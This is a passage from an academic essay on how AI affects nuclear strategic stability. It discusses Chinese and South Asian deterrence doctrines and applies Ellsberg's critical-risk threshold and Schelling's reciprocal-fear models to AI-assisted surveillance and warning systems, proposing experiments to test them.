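Her contrast with the West is also too simple. She says the West prefers transparency and mutual vulnerability, but Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on ambiguity. Jiang (2026) also points out in *What is nuclear order?* that the US government has been unwilling to recognise officially that its relationship with China rests on mutual vulnerability.

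Researchers could test part of the theory at little expense by giving one group of language models Russian doctrine and another group American doctrine, then asking both to interpret the same military movements. If Zatsepina's argument is right, the two groups will disagree with each other more than models given no doctrine do. If they don't, the theory would be much less convincing, at least for this kind of AI.

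### Chinese and South Asian ideas

Chinese scholars disagree about what strategic stability means. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes one school that refuses to separate nuclear weapons from wider political relations. Another, which includes technical experts and some military scholars, uses a narrow definition close to the original American one. Anyone building an AI system on "the Chinese view" would have to choose between them.

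Saalman also finds that Chinese analyses of AI and nuclear weapons draw on Western writing. This weakens the idea of two separate traditions, although analysts can borrow terms without accepting all the beliefs behind them. The meaning of an agreed phrase can also shift. In 2024 China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its November 2025 arms control paper returned to the broader wording of human control over "relevant weapons systems".

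China's approach to deterrence differs most clearly in its reliance on secrecy. Jiang writes that China has traditionally kept a small arsenal and revealed little about it to strengthen deterrence. A state that deters by hiding its weapons loses more from AI-assisted surveillance than one that deters by displaying a large force. The Chinese government could therefore see a serious threat in a satellite that the US government considers a modest improvement, even if both defined deterrence the same way.

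South Asian doctrines also differ from the Cold War pattern. India's official policy, published in 2003, promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to retaliate massively if attacked with them, but it keeps the option of using them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. Indian officials say little in public about AI in nuclear systems, and Saalman finds that academics and retired officers conduct most of the debate.

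Pakistani writers express their concerns in the familiar terms of deterrence theory. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) describes Pakistan's modernisation as an effort to keep its second-strike capability credible against, among other things, AI-enabled surveillance. In *Managed Stability to Competitive Deterrence*, another Pakistani scholar, Aqeel Akhtar, asks whether retaliatory forces will survive, whether rivals can tell defensive postures from offensive ones, and whether leaders will have time to deliberate. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* locates the present danger in conventional forces, where AI already affects how India and Pakistan might escalate.

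A Cold War strategist would have recognised all these questions, but the setting is different, including the shared border, the frequent crises and the role of outsiders. In the five crises that Yusuf and Zeb studied, American mediation helped end the fighting or confrontation. Cold War theory was mostly about two superpowers, with no stronger power that could mediate between them.

### When fear is enough to strike

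Rivals can start a war that neither wants even if they share a concept of deterrence. In 1960 the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how afraid a state has to be before it attacks. A simplified version of his formula compares two costs. Let *F* be the cost of striking first, *S* the cost of being struck, and *p* the state's belief that its rival is about to attack. If peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected cost of *pS*. The state strikes when this exceeds *F*, or:

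*p* > *F*/*S*

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If a state would suffer 100 units of harm from being struck and 90 from striking first, because the rival would retaliate with most of its weapons, it attacks only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If AI helped the state find more of those weapons and reduced the harm from striking first to 40 units, it would attack whenever it was more than 40 per cent sure.

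| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have secure weapons | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| The state can find many of its rival's weapons | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The rival can find many of the state's weapons | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| Each can find many of the other's weapons | 40 | 150 | 27% |

In the third row, the state has acquired nothing, but its threshold has still fallen because a rival that can destroy its forces could do it more harm. Ellsberg saw this problem in an American plan to put unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would have added little to American retaliation because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them. But they would have made an American first strike more damaging, which would have given both sides more reason to shoot early. Software that tracks mobile launchers poses a similar problem if it mainly helps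 the side that fires first.

The formula also shows where Waltz's argument is incomplete. If nuclear weapons became twice as destructive, the losses from striking first and from being struck might both double, to 180 and 200, and the threshold would stay at 90 per cent. A frightened state is cautious because it would lose nearly as much by striking first as by being struck, which depends on the rival's weapons surviving the first strike.

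The destructiveness of nuclear weapons does restrain a state that attacks for gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize has to be before such an attack is worthwhile. If launching the attack means a loss of 10, retaliation would mean a loss of 100, and the chance of disarming the rival is 50 per cent, the prize has to exceed 120. If the loss from retaliation would be 200, the prize has to exceed 220. But if AI raised the chance of success to 90 per cent, with the loss from retaliation still at 100, a prize of about 22 would be enough. Waltz's argument holds better for greedy leaders than for frightened ones, and AI that finds hidden weapons could undermine the restraint on both.

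### Beliefs about beliefs

AI can change a state's beliefs as well as the consequences of an attack. In the earlier false-alarm example, an alarm during a crisis raised the estimated chance of attack to 91 per cent, just above the higher threshold of 90. When a second, independent system reported no attack, the estimate fell to 9 per cent, well below the lower threshold of 40. In this model, AI could therefore prevent a war if it were reliable, or start one if it made a convincing error.

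Each state also has to guess what the other believes. In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) compared the problem to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar. Each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of fear. Schelling found that their fears need not feed each other and grow step by step, though it seems obvious that they should.

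Suppose each of two states knows there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will attack by mistake or through irrationality. The first will attack if it puts the chance of being attacked above 40 per cent, and the second if it puts it above 90 per cent. Neither attacks, and each knows that the other has no reason to, so their fears stay at 20 per cent. Now suppose the first state's estimate rises to 45 per cent, and the second knows it. The second can work out that the first will attack, so its fear jumps from 20 per cent to near certainty and it attacks too. The change from peace to war is sudden, with no gradual spiral of fear beforehand.

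Schelling's result depends on both sides knowing the relevant numbers, and AI could make them much harder to know. For example, a state might boast that its software can find hidden missiles when it cannot. The state would still strike first only if it put the chance of being attacked above 90 per cent, but its rival now thinks this threshold has fallen to 40 per cent. If the rival also thinks that the state puts the chance at 50 per cent, it will expect to be attacked and may strike first. The boast would then have made the state less safe, even though the state would have waited.

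A gradual spiral can also arise through warning systems. Schelling imagined each state deciding how much evidence its system needs before it triggers a response. A frightened state demands less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and does the same. If each state's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 per cent plus half of its rival's chance, both chances settle at 2 per cent. If each state instead adds nine-tenths of its rival's chance, both settle at 10 per cent, and if each adds all of it, the chances keep rising. AI that made fewer mistakes could lower the initial 1 per cent, but AI that adjusted quickly to every sign of danger could raise the fraction that each side adds.

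States would gain by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because the settings depend on how long people will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept, and a rival cannot observe either. Software that nobody can inspect makes this old problem more serious. Schelling also thought the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, much as Horowitz suggests sharing AI safety techniques. But Schelling warned that some improvements lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

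### What the theory still has to specify

The threshold model leaves out several things that AI makes more important, including capabilities that nobody can verify. Suppose a state thinks its tracking software will make its losses from striking first either 10 or 90, with equal probability. If its leaders care only about the average, they will act as if the losses were 50, and the uncertainty will have no effect. If they fear the worst case, they will be more cautious. The model does not predict which kind of leader to expect, so it cannot show whether Rehman is right that uncertainty may restrain attackers.

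A war game could test whether uncertainty about an AI's accuracy restrains attackers. Researchers might tell every team that its AI finds 90 per cent of enemy launchers on average, but tell half of the teams that the true figure could lie anywhere between 80 and 100 per cent. If uncertainty restrains attackers, these teams should strike less often than the others. This prediction may well fail, because the players in Schneider's war game seemed to trust their own cyber weapon despite a warning that nobody knew how long its effect would last.

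The model also treats a state's belief as a single number and leaves out how the state forms it. Suppose software puts the chance of attack at 60 per cent and experienced officers put it at 10 per cent. A president who gives the software 70 per cent of the weight arrives at 45 per cent, which is above the lower threshold, while one who gives it 30 per cent arrives at 25 per cent and waits. Theorists need to explain how leaders choose that weight and how a rival who cannot see it will estimate it.

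An experiment could test whether AI needs its own theory. Teams would receive the same mistaken estimate, with the same explanation, from either an AI or human analysts. Those who think machine advice is distinctive should predict that the two sets of teams would order nuclear alerts at different rates. If the rates were the same, existing theories of how leaders handle bad intelligence might be enough.

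A two-player model can give the wrong answer when a state faces two nuclear rivals, because it assumes that a first strike removes the whole danger. Suppose a state's threshold for striking first is a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, and each rival has a 25 per cent chance of attacking. The chance that at least one attacks is about 44 per cent, which seems high enough to justify a first strike. But striking one rival leaves the danger from the other in place. If being struck is a loss of 100, whether by one rival or both, then striking first brings a loss of 40 and lowers the expected loss from being attacked by only 19, from about 44 to 25, so the state should wait.

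A third rival can make war by mistake more likely. Schelling pointed out that two states have less reason to reduce the sensitivity of their warning systems when an attack could come from elsewhere. In a game, two rivals should therefore agree to smaller reductions when a third nuclear state is present. If they agreed to the same reductions with or without the third state, a two-player model would be adequate for this purpose. Theorists would also have to account for third parties that calm a crisis, as the United States did in South Asia.

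The threshold model also leaves out coercion, because its only choices are to strike or to wait. As in the Estonian scenario, a government facing a threat has to weigh the risk of refusing against the risk that remains if it obeys. AI may affect both by making a threat look more certain and a promise of restraint less believable.

The strategic assurance dilemma implies that teams given detailed AI surveillance of a rival's forces should be less willing to believe that the rival will stop if they give in. This prediction would be wrong if the surveillance made them more willing to believe it, perhaps because they could see the rival's launchers standing still. The experiment would need to include both sincere and lying rivals, since disbelief is a mistake only when the rival is sincere.

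### More theory or more guesses

One could object that all this only gives scholars better ways to guess. Nobody has measured the costs in the threshold model, and the change from 90 to 40 is an illustration, not an estimate of AI's effect. Theorists can always reach a different conclusion by adding another player, belief or kind of machine. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, finds too little unclassified analysis of how AI connects space, cyber and nuclear systems, and a more elaborate model would not supply the missing facts.

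*Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (2026) treats escalation as a game in which a fixed set of permitted moves determines who will be forced to act. It assumes the set of moves instead of deriving it from evidence, and it leaves out how much each side values what is at stake. The paper acknowledges that its results are "structural, not predictive". That is reasonable in mathematics, but a government could not use the results to decide whether to put AI in a warning system.

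Ellsberg called his own simple model "a machine for asking useful questions", and complained that officials who rejected such models as simplistic then made decisions with cruder ones they had never written down. He was right that an explicit model is easier to criticise. Someone who uses one to argue that AI surveillance will improve deterrence has to explain how it changes what each side stands to lose and what each side believes, and may discover that it helps only the side that fires first.

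But this is a reason to write assumptions down, not to produce a new theory for every technology. Schelling's model also has the merit of ruling something out, since it implies that fear should not grow gradually between two rational states that know each other's numbers. Johnson's fifth wave does not yet rule out any outcome in this way. It fits either result of a crisis involving AI, because one could attribute peace to human caution that survived and war to machines that destroyed it.
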